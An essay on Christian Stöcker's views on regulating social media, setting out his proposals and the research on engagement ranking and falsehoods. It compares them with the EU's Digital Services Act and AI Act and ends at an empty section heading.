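# Christian Stöcker on regulating platforms and AI: the Digital Services Act and the EU AI Act

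## Who Christian Stöcker is and what the two EU laws require

Christian Stöcker is a German cognitive psychologist and journalist who has been a professor of digital communication at the Hamburg University of Applied Sciences (HAW Hamburg) since 2016. He writes and speaks about how online platforms affect public debate, and he wants stricter duties for the companies that run them. Two EU laws now address much of this. The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets duties for online services, with the strictest for the largest social networks and search engines. The AI Act sets duties for those who make or use artificial intelligence. Stöcker presented his main proposals for platforms to a committee of the Bundestag, the German federal parliament, in January 2017, almost six years before the DSA, the earlier of the two laws, entered into force.

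### Career and sources

Stöcker completed a doctorate in cognitive psychology in 2003 and then took a degree in cultural criticism in Munich while freelancing for newspapers, according to the Drucker Forum's *Speakers Bios & Abstracts*. He joined SPIEGEL ONLINE, the website of the news magazine DER SPIEGEL, in 2005, working first on its science and internet desks and from 2011 as head of "Netzwelt", the desk for the internet, technology and media. At HAW Hamburg he runs a master's programme whose students spend their first year producing a city magazine in their own newsroom. He described the programme in *Information und Desinformation* (2024), a podcast interview for ZEVEDI, a German research centre on responsible digitalisation. His research at HAW Hamburg includes joint projects on software that detects false narratives in large sets of social media data. He considers this work useful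 but also an arms race.

According to the author's note at the bookseller Schweitzer Online, Stöcker has advised the Bundestag and its commission of inquiry on artificial intelligence. ZEVEDI's interviewer said state-level politicians had also consulted him, and that his expert work covered disinformation, the effect of algorithms on public debate and the transformation of the media.

The kind of source matters a good deal when judging what Stöcker thinks of a particular law. His most careful statements are his written answers to parliament. In *Fragenkatalog für das Fachgespräch*, Stöcker (2017) answered about fifteen questions two days before a hearing on fake news, social bots and hacking. The Bundestag's *Protokoll der 81. Sitzung* (2017) records that hearing, held by the Committee on the Digital Agenda. He had time to choose his words, and he notes where he has only anecdotes or where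 nobody has reliable figures. These answers are the best evidence of what he would ask of platforms and what he would forbid the state to do, but they predate the DSA and so cannot show what he thinks of it.

Stöcker's interview of June 2024 is decent evidence for his opinion on a few features of the DSA, but rather weak evidence for a settled verdict on the whole law. He gave it four months after the DSA had begun to apply in full, and he discusses the law by name. But he was speaking off the cuff, at one point cheerfully announcing that his outburst of anger was over, and regulation came up late. The interviewer had asked about technical and legal remedies together, and after discussing the technical ones he had to ask what the other half of the question was. He does not mention the AI Act, and his comments on AI concern faked pictures and voices.

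Stöcker's weekly SPIEGEL columns, "Der Rationalist", are dated and usually respond to an event, so they are a likely place to find his opinion of a bill while politicians are still fighting over it. He writes them to persuade, however. His books give him more room to explain his reasoning. They include *Nerd Attack!* (2011), a history of the digital world from the Commodore 64 to Facebook, *Das Experiment sind wir* ("We are the experiment"), and the later *Männer, die die Welt verbrennen* ("Men who are burning the world"), about disinformation on behalf of fossil fuels. Talks are the weakest kind of source because often only the announcement survives. For example, the speaker page for the trade event DIGITAL X only lists him under "Sustainability".

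### Three kinds of false or misleading information

In 2017 the Bundestag committee asked Stöcker about "fake news", and he used the same term in his answers. He defined it as false claims presented as news reports, such as an invented story that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump. But he already warned that the term had become a political weapon, since Trump was using it against reputable American media.

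By 2024 he had given up the term "fake news". He told ZEVEDI that it had been useless for civilised debate ever since Trump first took it up, because people who like to spread falsehoods themselves apply it to whatever does not suit them. He also objected that it covers both a newspaper's honest mistake and a deliberate lie, so everyone hears in it what they want to hear. He said that he and his colleagues had once surveyed experts on the subject, and the only point they all agreed on was that people should stop using the term.

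In its place he uses a distinction that he credits to the researcher Claire Wardle (2017):

- **Disinformation** is false information from someone who knows that it is false.
- **Misinformation** is false information from someone who believes it and passes it on in good faith.
- **Malinformation** need not be false at all. The speaker presents it so as to deceive or do harm, for example by talking only about the rare injuries from a vaccine and leaving out the far greater harm that the vaccine prevents.

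The vaccine example is Stöcker's, and it stretches Wardle's category of malinformation somewhat. Wardle mainly means genuine material that someone releases to hurt a person, such as a leaked private message. Stöcker means strategic omission and emphasis, which are much more common and much harder to tell apart from ordinary political argument.

Whether a false statement is disinformation or misinformation depends on whether the speaker knows it is false, so the same sentence can change category as it spreads. Stöcker gives an example, although he uses it to make a point about journalism. During the G20 summit in Hamburg, a WhatsApp voice message circulated in which a woman, apparently a police officer, described an attack on the emergency department of the St. Georg hospital. Some Hamburg newspapers reported the attack as fact, but when Stöcker's students phoned the hospital, it said there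 had been none. If somebody invented the message, that person was spreading disinformation, but the people who forwarded it in alarm and the newspapers that believed it were spreading misinformation. Stöcker suspects that misinformation may now be the larger problem, because falsehoods get their reach from the people who pass them on.

The distinction is also hard to apply, and Stöcker does not always keep to it. In the same interview he attacks the word "Kohlewinter" (coal winter), which the tabloid *Bild* and some conservative members of parliament used to argue that closing Germany's last nuclear plants had been a grave mistake. He calls this clear and deliberate disinformation, because Germany was generating less electricity from coal than at any time since 1959. If that figure is right, the claim of a coal winter was false, but this does not show that the people who made it knew it was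 false, as his own definition requires. A public authority that had to punish disinformation would have to prove intent in each case, which is one practical reason why a law on platforms might start with something other than disinformation.

### The Digital Services Act

The DSA covers companies that transmit or store what other people provide, from internet access providers to web hosts, online marketplaces and social networks. It applies to any of them that serve users in the EU, wherever the company is based. Their duties depend on the type of service and increase with its size. Firms with fewer than 50 staff and no more than 10 million euros in turnover are exempt from most of the rules for platforms. The law entered into force in November 2022 and has applied in full since 17 February 2024.

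The Digital Services Act is built on a conditional exemption from liability. If a user posts a libel on a social network, the network is not liable as long as it does not know about the post. Once it knows, it keeps the exemption only if it quickly removes the post or blocks access to it. If it loses the exemption, a court can apply the ordinary national law on liability, but the company is not automatically liable. Member states may not require a service to monitor everything its users post.

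Companies usually learn of illegal content through a procedure called notice and action. Every hosting service, however small, must offer an easy electronic way to report content that someone considers illegal. It must decide on each report carefully and tell the sender what it decided. If a report is precise enough for a diligent company to recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination, the company counts as knowing about the content and may lose the exemption.

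Further obligations apply to very large online platforms and search engines, which are services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the European Commission has designated as such. They must assess the systemic risks from their design and use, including risks to elections, public health and fundamental rights. They must then act to reduce those risks, pay for an independent audit and give vetted researchers access to data.

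Under the DSA, content is illegal only if it breaks another EU law or the law of a member state, so a false statement is not illegal as such. Holocaust denial is a crime in Germany, so a notice about it can trigger the duty to act. The claim that vaccines are poison is false but lawful in most contexts, and the notice-and-action rules do not cover it. The DSA imposes duties relating to such a claim only when it spreads on a very large platform and the spread amounts to a systemic risk. Even then, those duties concern how the platform works, for instance what it recommends and to whom, and the claim stays lawful.

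The European Commission supervises the special duties of the very large services. The other duties are supervised by a national coordinator in the country where the company is established, which for many of the big firms is Ireland. Germany's coordinator is the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for telecommunications and energy networks. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

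### The AI Act

The AI Act, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), classifies AI systems by use, whereas the DSA classifies platforms by size. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists four levels of risk, with hardly any duties at the lowest. The highest level covers nine prohibited practices, including harmful manipulation, social scoring, emotion recognition at work and in schools, and the untargeted scraping of pictures from the internet to build face recognition databases.

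High-risk systems are the category below the banned ones, and companies may sell them if the systems meet many conditions. The European Commission's examples include software that scores exams, sorts job applications or decides on credit, and AI in robot-assisted surgery. Providers must manage risks, keep technical documentation and logs, and make human oversight possible. Before the system goes on the market, they must also put it through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the requirements.

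The transparency duties are the part ordinary users are most likely to notice. Bergt (2026) explained in *Neue Regeln für künstliche Intelligenz*, published in the newspaper *taz*, that people must be told when they are dealing with a chatbot, and that AI-generated content must be recognisable to humans and machines, for example through a watermark.

The AI Act covers general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots and many other products, in a separate chapter because they have thousands of uses and so can't be assigned a risk level by use. Their providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models must also test for systemic risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. In the AI Act, "systemic risk" means the risk of large-scale harm from a model's capabilities, which differs from its meaning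 in the DSA.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and was originally to apply in stages until August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules were due to apply, and postponed them by a year or more. Lawmakers justified the delay by saying that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up their authorities. Germany, for example, missed the August 2025 deadline for naming its authorities, which the Science Media Center's *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act* attributes to the early collapse of the governing coalition. As of December 2026, the dates are as follows.

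| Date | What applies from then on |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Eight of the nine bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Ninth ban, on AI that generates intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material; marking of AI content by systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 |
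| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit and education (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices (originally 2 August 2027) |

Only providers of older systems got the extra four months for marking content. The other transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine, were not delayed, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator. High-risk systems already on the market when their rules begin to apply need not comply until someone significantly changes their design, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

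The AI Act does not name social networks' ranking algorithms, the software that decides which posts a user sees first, among its banned or high-risk uses. According to the recitals of the European Union's 2026 regulation, the DSA's risk assessments, countermeasures and audits are the first point of entry for examining AI that is part of a very large platform. The Commission supervises such systems under both laws, and its AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards. The DSA is therefore the law that matters first for the social media feeds that trouble Stöcker most.

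## How ranking for engagement spreads falsehoods

Stöcker's case for regulating social media feeds starts with how they rank posts. Platforms favor the posts they expect to draw the most reactions or viewing time, and anger reliably produces both. This gives falsehoods an advantage, even if nobody at the company wants that, because a liar can invent whatever will infuriate the most people, while someone reporting facts is limited to what is true.

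He worked this out in detail with Konrad Lischka, then a project manager at the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. In *Digitale Öffentlichkeit*, Lischka and Stöcker (2017) reviewed the research on ranking at Google and Facebook and on the psychology of their users. They concluded that search engines and social networks had a large but not yet decisive influence on public opinion, and noted that only 6 per cent of German internet users named social networks as their main source of news. Their English summary, *The digital public* (2017), mistakenly gives this as "neither a large nor defining influence", which the full English edition of 2018 corrects.

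Stöcker described this outcome as unintended in the title of a later book chapter, *How Facebook and Google Accidentally Created a Perfect Ecosystem for Targeted Disinformation* (2020). By 2024 he made an exception for X, formerly Twitter. He told ZEVEDI that its owner, Elon Musk, was deliberately rebuilding it to attract the far right.

### From news editors to ranking algorithms

Journalists have argued for about a century about what makes something newsworthy. Lischka and Stöcker use a list by the journalism researcher Siegfried Weischenberg, who separates an event's significance (its scale and consequences) from the audience's interest in it, which depends on proximity, prominence, topicality and human interest. In 2024, Stöcker gave the example that a train crash in Bavaria interests Germans more than one in India, unless the German film star Til Schweiger is on the Indian train. Newsrooms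 weigh these criteria very differently, and some of the criteria are hardly noble, but Stöcker takes it for granted that a news item must first of all be correct.

Platforms have no such entry condition. Facebook favoured videos that people watched to the end or with the sound on, explaining that videos tend to be more engaging than other posts. From this explanation, Lischka and Stöcker infer that most, perhaps all, of Facebook's signals serve to predict engagement, meaning measurable reactions such as likes, shares and comments. If so, a post's content affects its ranking only through how users react to it.

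Reactions are a poor measure of importance. People often react on impulse, and platforms make reacting as easy as possible. Some share articles without reading them, or mainly to show which camp they belong to. Facebook also misread some of its users for a while, taking them to be annoyed by posts they hid because they had finished reading them. In 2015 it emerged that these users, 5 per cent of the total, accounted for 85 per cent of all hidden posts. Users can also react only to what the software has already chosen for them, so each round of reactions partly reflects the previous round of ranking.

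### What each service rewards

In his 2024 interview Stöcker said that Google learns from which link people click and how long they stay away afterwards, because a long absence suggests that they found something interesting. This simplifies what he and Lischka had written seven years earlier. At that time Google said it used more than 200 signals, and one of its managers named a page's content and the links pointing to it as the most important. Clicks and the time people took to return counted only indirectly, because the data on them were patchier and less reliable.

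According to Stöcker, Facebook optimises for shares, comments, likes and other emoji reactions rather than clicks. Both awe and anger can produce these responses, and he called Donald Trump an ideal social media president because Trump constantly generates outrage. Stöcker thinks X works in much the same way. Instagram seems somewhat less grim to him because it is built around pictures and lacks Facebook's kind of sharing.

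YouTube counts watch time, including the time people spend on the videos that follow. If viewers leave once a video has answered their question, that video therefore counts for less in the ranking than one that leads to hours of viewing.

TikTok tests each video on increasingly large audiences. According to Stöcker, it first shows a new video to ten accounts. If enough of them react or keep watching, TikTok shows it to 100, and if enough of those respond, to 1,000. Even a video from an unknown account therefore needs to pass only two tests to reach 1,000 people.

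Stöcker doesn't say how many responses a video needs to reach the next audience, but an invented threshold of 30 per cent shows how strongly such a scheme can reward provocation. Suppose each viewer has a 20 per cent chance of responding to an accurate video and a 40 per cent chance of responding to a made-up, more infuriating one. The accurate video has a 32 per cent chance of getting at least three responses from its first ten viewers, but only about a 1 per cent chance of getting at least 30 from the next 100, so its chance of reaching the audience of 1,000 is about 0.4 per cent. For the infuriating video, the chances at the two stages are 83 and 99 per cent, which gives it an 82 per cent chance of reaching that audience. Doubling the response rate makes the video more than 200 times as likely to get there. TikTok's real system is certainly more complicated, and Stöcker complained that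 outsiders cannot look into people's feeds to see what it does.

### The autocomplete case

Stöcker gives the example of a search engine that, in January 2017, responded to the German for "is the Holoc…" by suggesting the question of whether the Holocaust was a lie. On 20 January, the results for that question included several pages denying the Holocaust. In his written answers to the Bundestag, Stöcker explained that the software merely records what people type, click and pass on, but users often read its suggestions as recommendations.

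He returned to the case in 2024 and named Google as the company. He said he had repeatedly written to its European press spokesman because the deniers' sites were still there. He blamed the feedback from clicks, arguing that deniers who search for denial find the pages fascinating and stay for a long time, and the software treats this as a sign of quality. He added a more recent example, in which Google completed "vaccinations are" with "poison". Four of the first six results for that phrase were anti-vaccine sites.

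These are one man's searches, and he could only guess at the explanation because he could not inspect the software. There is better evidence that people trust what a search engine shows them. Lischka and Stöcker cite a 2009 experiment in which 91 per cent of participants never went beyond the first page of results. They also describe how the actor William Shatner, in a Twitter quarrel about an autism charity, googled the oncologist David Gorski and shared what he found with 2.5 million followers. One of the articles, from a conspiracy theorist's website, called Gorski a paid liar for the vaccine industry.

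Even in 2017, though, popularity was not the only thing that counted in Google's ranking. In response to the Holocaust results, Google changed the manual for the people it pays to rate search results so that they could mark pages as upsetting or offensive, and it gave Holocaust denial as an example. It also told them to give the lowest rating for usefulness to pages that contradict well-established history, unless the user was clearly looking for such views. These ratings do not move individual pages up or down, but Google uses them to judge changes to its ranking.

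### Anger, reactions and falsehoods

The early steps of Stöcker's argument are fairly well supported. Lischka and Stöcker cite a study by Stieglitz and Dang-Xuan of 5,636 posts on the Facebook pages of German parties in 2011. The more negative a post's wording, the more comments it drew, while positive wording had no such effect. On Twitter, the same researchers found that emotional tweets, whether positive or negative, got more retweets, and that negative ones had an extra advantage in only part of the data. The evidence that emotion in general increases engagement is therefore stronger than the evidence that anger in particular does.

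Lischka and Stöcker admitted that such studies cannot separate the effect of ranking from ordinary human habits. Milli, Carroll, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, came closer to doing so by comparing the tweets Twitter's algorithm chose for about 800 users in early 2023 with those the same users would have seen in chronological order. Of the political tweets the algorithm chose, 62 per cent expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent in the chronological feed. When asked, users did not prefer the algorithm's political choices. This is good evidence that ranking for engagement favours anger, at least on Twitter in early 2023.

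Stöcker bases his claim that falsehoods spread faster than facts on *The Spread of True and False News Online*, which Vosoughi, Roy and Aral published in *Science* in 2018. They traced about 126,000 cascades on Twitter from 2006 to 2017, each made up of a tweet and the chain of retweets that followed it. About three million people had taken part, and fact-checking organisations had already judged the stories true, false or mixed. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, whereas the top 1 per cent of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people, and false stories were 70 per cent more likely to be retweeted. Bots did not explain the gap, because they spread true and false stories about equally.

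Stöcker summarised the result as disinformation spreading faster, more broadly and more deeply than facts. Juul and Ugander (2021) reanalysed the same data in *Comparing Information Diffusion Mechanisms by Matching on Cascade Size*. A cascade that reaches more people will usually also have longer chains of retweets and more people at each step, so they compared true and false cascades of equal size. Nearly all the differences in shape vanished. False stories seem to form larger cascades simply because people are somewhat more likely to pass them on. Stöcker's argument still holds, since it requires only that falsehoods reach more people, but the greater depth and breadth he described mostly follow from that larger reach.

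A more serious difficulty is that the 2018 study measured retweeting by people, not ranking by software. Lischka and Stöcker themselves say that Twitter began to personalise its feed only in early 2015, after most of the period the study covers. If anything, the study shows that falsehoods did well without a ranking algorithm. Vosoughi and his colleagues did not test whether ranking by reactions would increase their lead, though it is reasonable to expect that it would. They also did not establish who was lying, so by Stöcker's definitions they studied false information in general, not disinformation. Their main sample also leaves out most ordinary news, because people don't send it to fact-checkers.

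The replies to false stories in that study mostly expressed surprise, fear and disgust, which is not quite the outrage Stöcker has in mind. *Misinformation Exploits Outrage to Spread Online* (McLoughlin, Brady, Goolsbee et al., 2024) supports him better. On both Facebook and Twitter, links to unreliable sources provoked more outrage than links to trustworthy ones, and links that provoked more outrage were shared more. In the paper's experiments, people were also more willing to share outrageous headlines without reading the article.

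### What happens when the ranking changes

The weakest part of the argument is its implication that switching off ranking for engagement would reduce falsehoods, because the largest test found the opposite. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. For three months around the 2020 US presidential election, they gave randomly chosen users a chronological feed and compared them with users who kept the usual one. More than 23,000 people took part on Facebook and more than 21,000 on Instagram.

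The users with chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. But the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose, by about two thirds on Facebook. The researchers found no significant effect on polarisation or political knowledge.

This does not refute Stöcker outright, because Facebook's usual feed did not rank posts by engagement alone. It also included measures against unreliable sources, which a chronological feed drops. Bagchi, Menczer, Lundquist and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social Media Algorithms Can Curb Misinformation, but Do They?* that Meta had introduced emergency measures around the election, and that untrustworthy news became less visible in the usual feed during the experiment. The comparison may therefore make the algorithm look better than it normally is. In a companion experiment, Guess and his colleagues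 removed all reshared posts from some users' Facebook feeds, and those users saw less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources. That fits Stöcker's view that falsehoods owe their reach to the people who pass them on. Stöcker and Lischka had also dismissed chronological feeds in 2017 as impractical, given the number of posts.

Later experiments on X found effects on political attitudes. In *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski, Jia and colleagues (2025) did not need the company's cooperation, because 1,256 users installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds during the 2024 US election campaign. The extension used a language model to spot posts expressing hostility to the other party or contempt for democracy, and for ten days it moved them down in some people's feeds and up in others'. Feelings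 towards the other party warmed by about two points on a 100-point scale in the first group and cooled by about as much in the second. The effect is small, but the researchers equate it with about three years of change in such feelings in the United States.

For *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues assigned almost 5,000 American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the algorithm became more active and moved towards conservative positions on some issues, such as the criminal investigations into Trump. Those who switched it off did not move back, probably because the algorithm had led them to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following. The same may have happened on Facebook, in which case we could learn little about the effects of earlier years of ranking from three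 months with a chronological feed.

But neither experiment on X tested whether ranking favours falsehoods. They make it more plausible that the order of posts in a feed can influence politics. The claim that promoting angry posts also promotes falsehoods still rests mostly on studies of what people choose to share.

The extent to which ranking spreads falsehoods probably also differs between services and over time. At the Science Media Center's 2024 press briefing *Soziale Medien, Meinungsbildung und Regulierung*, the communication researcher Christian Hoffmann said that algorithms had often boosted emotionally worded falsehoods in the 2010s. He thought that this was probably still the tendency but no longer true of every platform, since Meta, for example, had begun to give political posts less reach. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would reverse that policy.

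Hoffmann also argued that a falsehood in an established news outlet can do more damage than one on social media, because such outlets have more reach and credibility. Stöcker attacks the platforms, but he told ZEVEDI that disinformation from supposedly reputable media might be at least as big a problem. Changing how platforms rank posts would do little about a claim like "Kohlewinter" when a newspaper spreads it to its own readers.

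## What platforms should have to do, and how the Digital Services Act compares

In January 2017, Stöcker wanted platforms to label and correct falsehoods and perhaps rank them lower, but he did not want the state to decide what is false. The DSA stays within most of the limits he wanted for the state. It contains rather little of what he proposed against falsehoods, because its duties mainly concern illegal content and how platforms work.

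### His proposals to the Bundestag

In his written answers to the committee, Stöcker said the duty to act against fake news fell first on the media, then on platforms, users and other public figures. But most of his specific proposals were for platforms, and he was more certain of some than of others.

Stöcker insisted that platforms should at least label a story as false once somebody has shown beyond doubt that it is, and said their ranking software could take the label into account. At the time, platforms relied on users to flag false stories, which he thought useful but plainly not enough.

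He was more tentative about letting journalistic or scientific quality count in the ranking. News outlets might rank higher if they committed to something like the Pressekodex, the German press's code of ethics. But new outlets would have to be able to join the list of those committed, and someone would have to punish breaches of the code faster and more strictly than before, or the list would lose its credibility.

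Stöcker's most distinctive idea was that platforms should show a correction to everyone who had seen a clearly false story, in the same place in their feed. Similarly, German press law lets people demand that a newspaper print their reply to a false claim about them as prominently as the original. With his proposal, he thought, the falsehood would no longer almost inevitably reach more people than the correction. The committee worried that this would require a database of who had shared what with whom, and he replied that the platforms already had one.

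The committee also asked whether networks should face stricter liability for posts they accept as advertising. Stöcker called this conceivable, at least for articles that open inside the network and carry advertising there, as Facebook's Instant Articles did. A platform that earned money from proven disinformation could then be liable for it.

His other proposals were about complaints. In his experience, which he called anecdotal, Facebook sometimes cleared posts that plainly broke German law. He suggested that independent bodies, loosely modelled on the authorities that supervise private broadcasting in the German states, continually check complaint systems with test cases. He also wanted platforms to employ more and better-trained people. He thought prosecutors and courts needed more staff too, arguing that social media multiply insults and incitement without adding people who can prosecute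 them.

### Who decides what is false

Stöcker rejected a proposed government centre against disinformation on principle, and he doubted it would be constitutional. He wrote that truth and untruth are not categories for regulators. He did not object to the state funding researchers, journalists and civil society groups that check claims. Courts would still enforce the laws that cover particular lies, such as Holocaust denial or false claims that violate someone's personal rights. He would allow blocking orders only against crimes and violations on which courts had conclusively ruled, because he feared anything more would further weaken trust in the media.

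He explained the reason more bluntly to ZEVEDI in June 2024, saying that a state that bans lying needs an institution to decide what a lie is, and that any such institution is totalitarian. He also said that the right to free expression does not include a right to an audience. He imagined someone telling a platform that a particular post was clearly false, but he did not say who would do this.

Stöcker had left the same gap in 2017. The corrections he proposed depended on clearing houses, outside bodies that would work with the platforms on disputed content, but he admitted that nobody had settled who decides that a claim is false, when, and on what basis. He thought investigative networks and the German Press Council could help, and mentioned that Facebook was already setting up a partnership with the newsroom Correctiv.

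The gap matters because his labels, corrections and liability rule all depend on a finding that something is false. He also never said whether a clearing house's finding would bind the platform. A platform could ignore a finding that wasn't binding, but if findings were binding, the law would be enforcing an official version of the truth, even though a private body had written it. That is close to what he wanted to rule out, and state funding for the clearing houses would make the problem worse.

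He limits the danger by demanding proof beyond doubt, but this also narrows what the scheme covers. It would catch invented quotations and fabricated events, but not the vaccine story that reports only the rare injuries, since every sentence in it may be true. And for a claim like "Kohlewinter", the clearing house would have to rule against a national newspaper during a political argument, when its own independence would be hardest to defend.

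### The nearest rules in the DSA

The table compares Stöcker's proposals with the closest articles of the DSA. It includes one proposal that he did not make to the committee, but made with Lischka in June 2017. Similarities between the proposals and the DSA are not evidence that he influenced the law.

| Stöcker's proposal | Nearest DSA articles | What the DSA contains |
|---|---|---|
| Label proven falsehoods | 35 | No general duty; a label is one possible measure against a systemic risk |
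| Let quality count in ranking | 27, 35, 38 | Platforms must explain their main ranking criteria; very large ones must offer a feed without profiling and may have to adjust their ranking to reduce a systemic risk |
| Show corrections to users who saw the falsehood | None | Under Article 17, platforms must explain a restriction to the person who posted, not to the audience |
| Consider liability for income from proven disinformation | 6 | Liability turns on knowledge of illegal content, not on income |
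| Have independent bodies test complaint systems | 20, 21, 37 | Internal appeals, outside dispute bodies and, for very large platforms, yearly audits |
| More staff for platforms, prosecutors and courts | 20, 42 | Qualified staff must supervise appeals, and very large platforms must publish figures on their moderators; nothing on courts |
| Open data to outside researchers | 40 | Very large platforms must give researchers access to public data and, after vetting, to internal data |

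The Digital Services Act comes closest to Lischka and Stöcker's proposals on researcher access. They complained that neither researchers nor authorities could get the data they needed to detect, for example, a ranking that favoured one political side. They wanted platforms to share data voluntarily and legislators to compel them where necessary, as Article 40 does.

Under the DSA, users who disagree with a platform's decision can appeal to the company and then take the case to a certified outside body. These bodies are the law's closest equivalent to Stöcker's clearing houses, because they can also judge whether a lawful post broke the platform's own rules, including any rule against misinformation. But they decide only the cases people bring, and their decisions do not bind the platform. The yearly audits could include test complaints, but the platform chooses and pays the auditor, whereas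 Stöcker had in mind something more like a public supervisor.

Stöcker's proposals for corrections and a liability rule have no real counterpart in the DSA. The code of conduct on disinformation, which the Commission brought under the DSA in 2025, includes commitments to cut off advertising money for disinformation, but signing it is voluntary, and X left its predecessor in 2023.

The DSA only partly covers Stöcker's proposal that platforms label proven falsehoods. Article 35 mentions marking deepfakes as a possible measure, but not marking false stories. This difference took on practical importance in January 2025, when Meta announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States. AlgorithmWatch's *Statement on Meta's Announcement to Gut Moderation and Fact-checking* argued that such cuts may increase the risks the DSA obliges platforms to reduce, but conceded that it was not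 entirely clear how the EU could respond if Meta made them in Europe. Under Stöcker's proposal, Meta would have had to keep labelling proven falsehoods.

Stöcker and the DSA place similar limits on the state. The DSA creates no authority that rules on what is true, and an official order to act against a post must be based on a law that the post breaks. But the DSA allows the state somewhat more than Stöcker did, because administrative authorities as well as courts can issue such orders if national law lets them, without waiting for a court to rule.

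### The Pope's endorsement under both schemes

Stöcker's example shows how much the two schemes differ in practice. In 2016 wtoe5news.com, a website posing as a news outlet, made up a story that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump, and pro-Trump sites picked it up. According to the BuzzFeed analysis he cited, the story drew more reactions, comments and shares on Facebook than the most popular campaign story from any mainstream American outlet. Stöcker thought a brief look at the source was enough to expose it as fake.

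Under his scheme, a clearing house would determine that the story was false and Facebook would label it. The label could lower the story's ranking, and everyone who had already seen it would see a correction in their feed. His liability rule would probably not apply, because the story was on an outside website and Facebook was not showing its own advertising within the article. The state would not block the page or rule on whether the Pope had endorsed anyone.

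If the story spread among German users today, anyone could report it under Article 16, but the report would have to show that the story was illegal. Fay Carathanassis, a researcher at the Bavarian digital research institute bidt, explained in 2025 that the German criminal code's rules on false statements mainly concern false allegations about people. An invented endorsement is hardly a typical case of defamation. The Pope might have a civil claim, since German courts protect people against words they never said, and a precise notice from his lawyers could oblige Facebook to act. Facebook probably would not have to act on a notice from an ordinary user who only said that the story was false.

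That leaves systemic risk, which under Article 34 includes harm to civic discourse and elections. One hoax would hardly qualify, but a wave of them before an election could. Facebook would then have to reduce the risk, but it could largely choose how. For example, it could label the stories, recommend them less or work with fact-checkers. The Commission could fine it for doing too little, though perhaps long after the vote. People who had believed a hoax might never see a correction.

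Stöcker's scheme would help those readers more if someone credible ran the clearing house. The DSA doesn't need anyone to fill that role, but it lets the company decide how to handle most individual falsehoods.

### What he has said about the DSA since

Stöcker was hopeful about the Digital Services Act at first. In HAW Hamburg's *Elon Musk has damaged more than he's fixed*, an interview from late 2022, he named it as one of the tools the EU could use to hold Twitter to certain standards. He also attacked the blue tick Musk had begun to sell, saying it verified only that the buyer had entered a form of payment. Fake accounts with these ticks had just spread false news in the names of American companies, whose shares then lost billions of dollars in value. Stöcker's ideal was a publicly funded network, free of both state interference and the commercial logic of the existing platforms.

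By June 2024 Stöcker was impatient with the DSA, which he told ZEVEDI had not really got going yet. He could not ask 1,000 people to show him their Facebook feeds to work out what the algorithm promotes, because they would breach Facebook's terms of use and the company could cut him off. TikTok was even harder to study. One user's feed might consist entirely of material from the far-right party AfD and another's of martial arts and table tennis tricks, and outsiders could see neither. Even Markus Bösch, who writes a newsletter on TikTok and had worked with Stöcker, had never seen six of the ten most successful TikTok videos of 2023.

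He also complained that illegal content stayed online. When people reported posts on X that even a layperson could recognise as unlawful, X usually replied that the posts did not violate its terms. His research staff had reported Telegram channels that used a swastika as their logo, and nothing happened. He concluded that the authorities evidently had no legal power over Telegram.

The conclusion goes too far as a statement about the law. A swastika as a channel's logo is among the clearest cases of illegal content under German law, and the DSA obliges Telegram to process reports of it. But the Commission had not designated Telegram as a very large platform at the time, so enforcement depended on a national coordinator. Stöcker did not say when his staff sent the reports. If they sent them before February 2024, their experience shows why Europe needed the law and is not evidence that the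 law had failed.

He also wanted each platform to have someone who answers the phone when authorities call, and the DSA does require a contact point for them. In the meantime, he said, platforms were disrupting public life and authorities were far too weak to stop them.

### Should politicians leave X?

In the same interview, Stöcker called it outrageous that German politics was still conducted on X. He said elected representatives should not produce content for a platform on which Musk chats with the AfD politician Björn Höcke. He considered leaving X a case-by-case decision for journalists, and expected them to follow if the politicians left, because each group was on X because of the other.

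He gave nearly the opposite advice about TikTok. The AfD was reaching young people there who had no other source of information, so he thought it would be disastrous for journalists and other parties to stay away. He can defend the difference, since he believes Musk runs X with sinister intent and that X is useful to politicians mainly for reaching journalists, who could move to another platform. But the argument for staying where the audience is also applies to X, at least while many voters use it.

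Some institutions have since left X. More than 60 German-language universities announced in January 2025 that they were leaving (DW, *As Musk pushes AfD, German officials consider ditching X*, 2025). The Greens, the SPD and the Left followed together in May 2026, and the Green politician Dröge (2026) called on the chancellor and the ministries to stop using X for their public relations. Brussels Signal (2026) objected that Bluesky, Threads and Mastodon have far fewer politically active users in Germany. That is a fair objection to three parties leaving on their own, but it applies less to Stöcker's idea that politicians in general should leave and take the journalists with them.

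### Enforcement since December 2025

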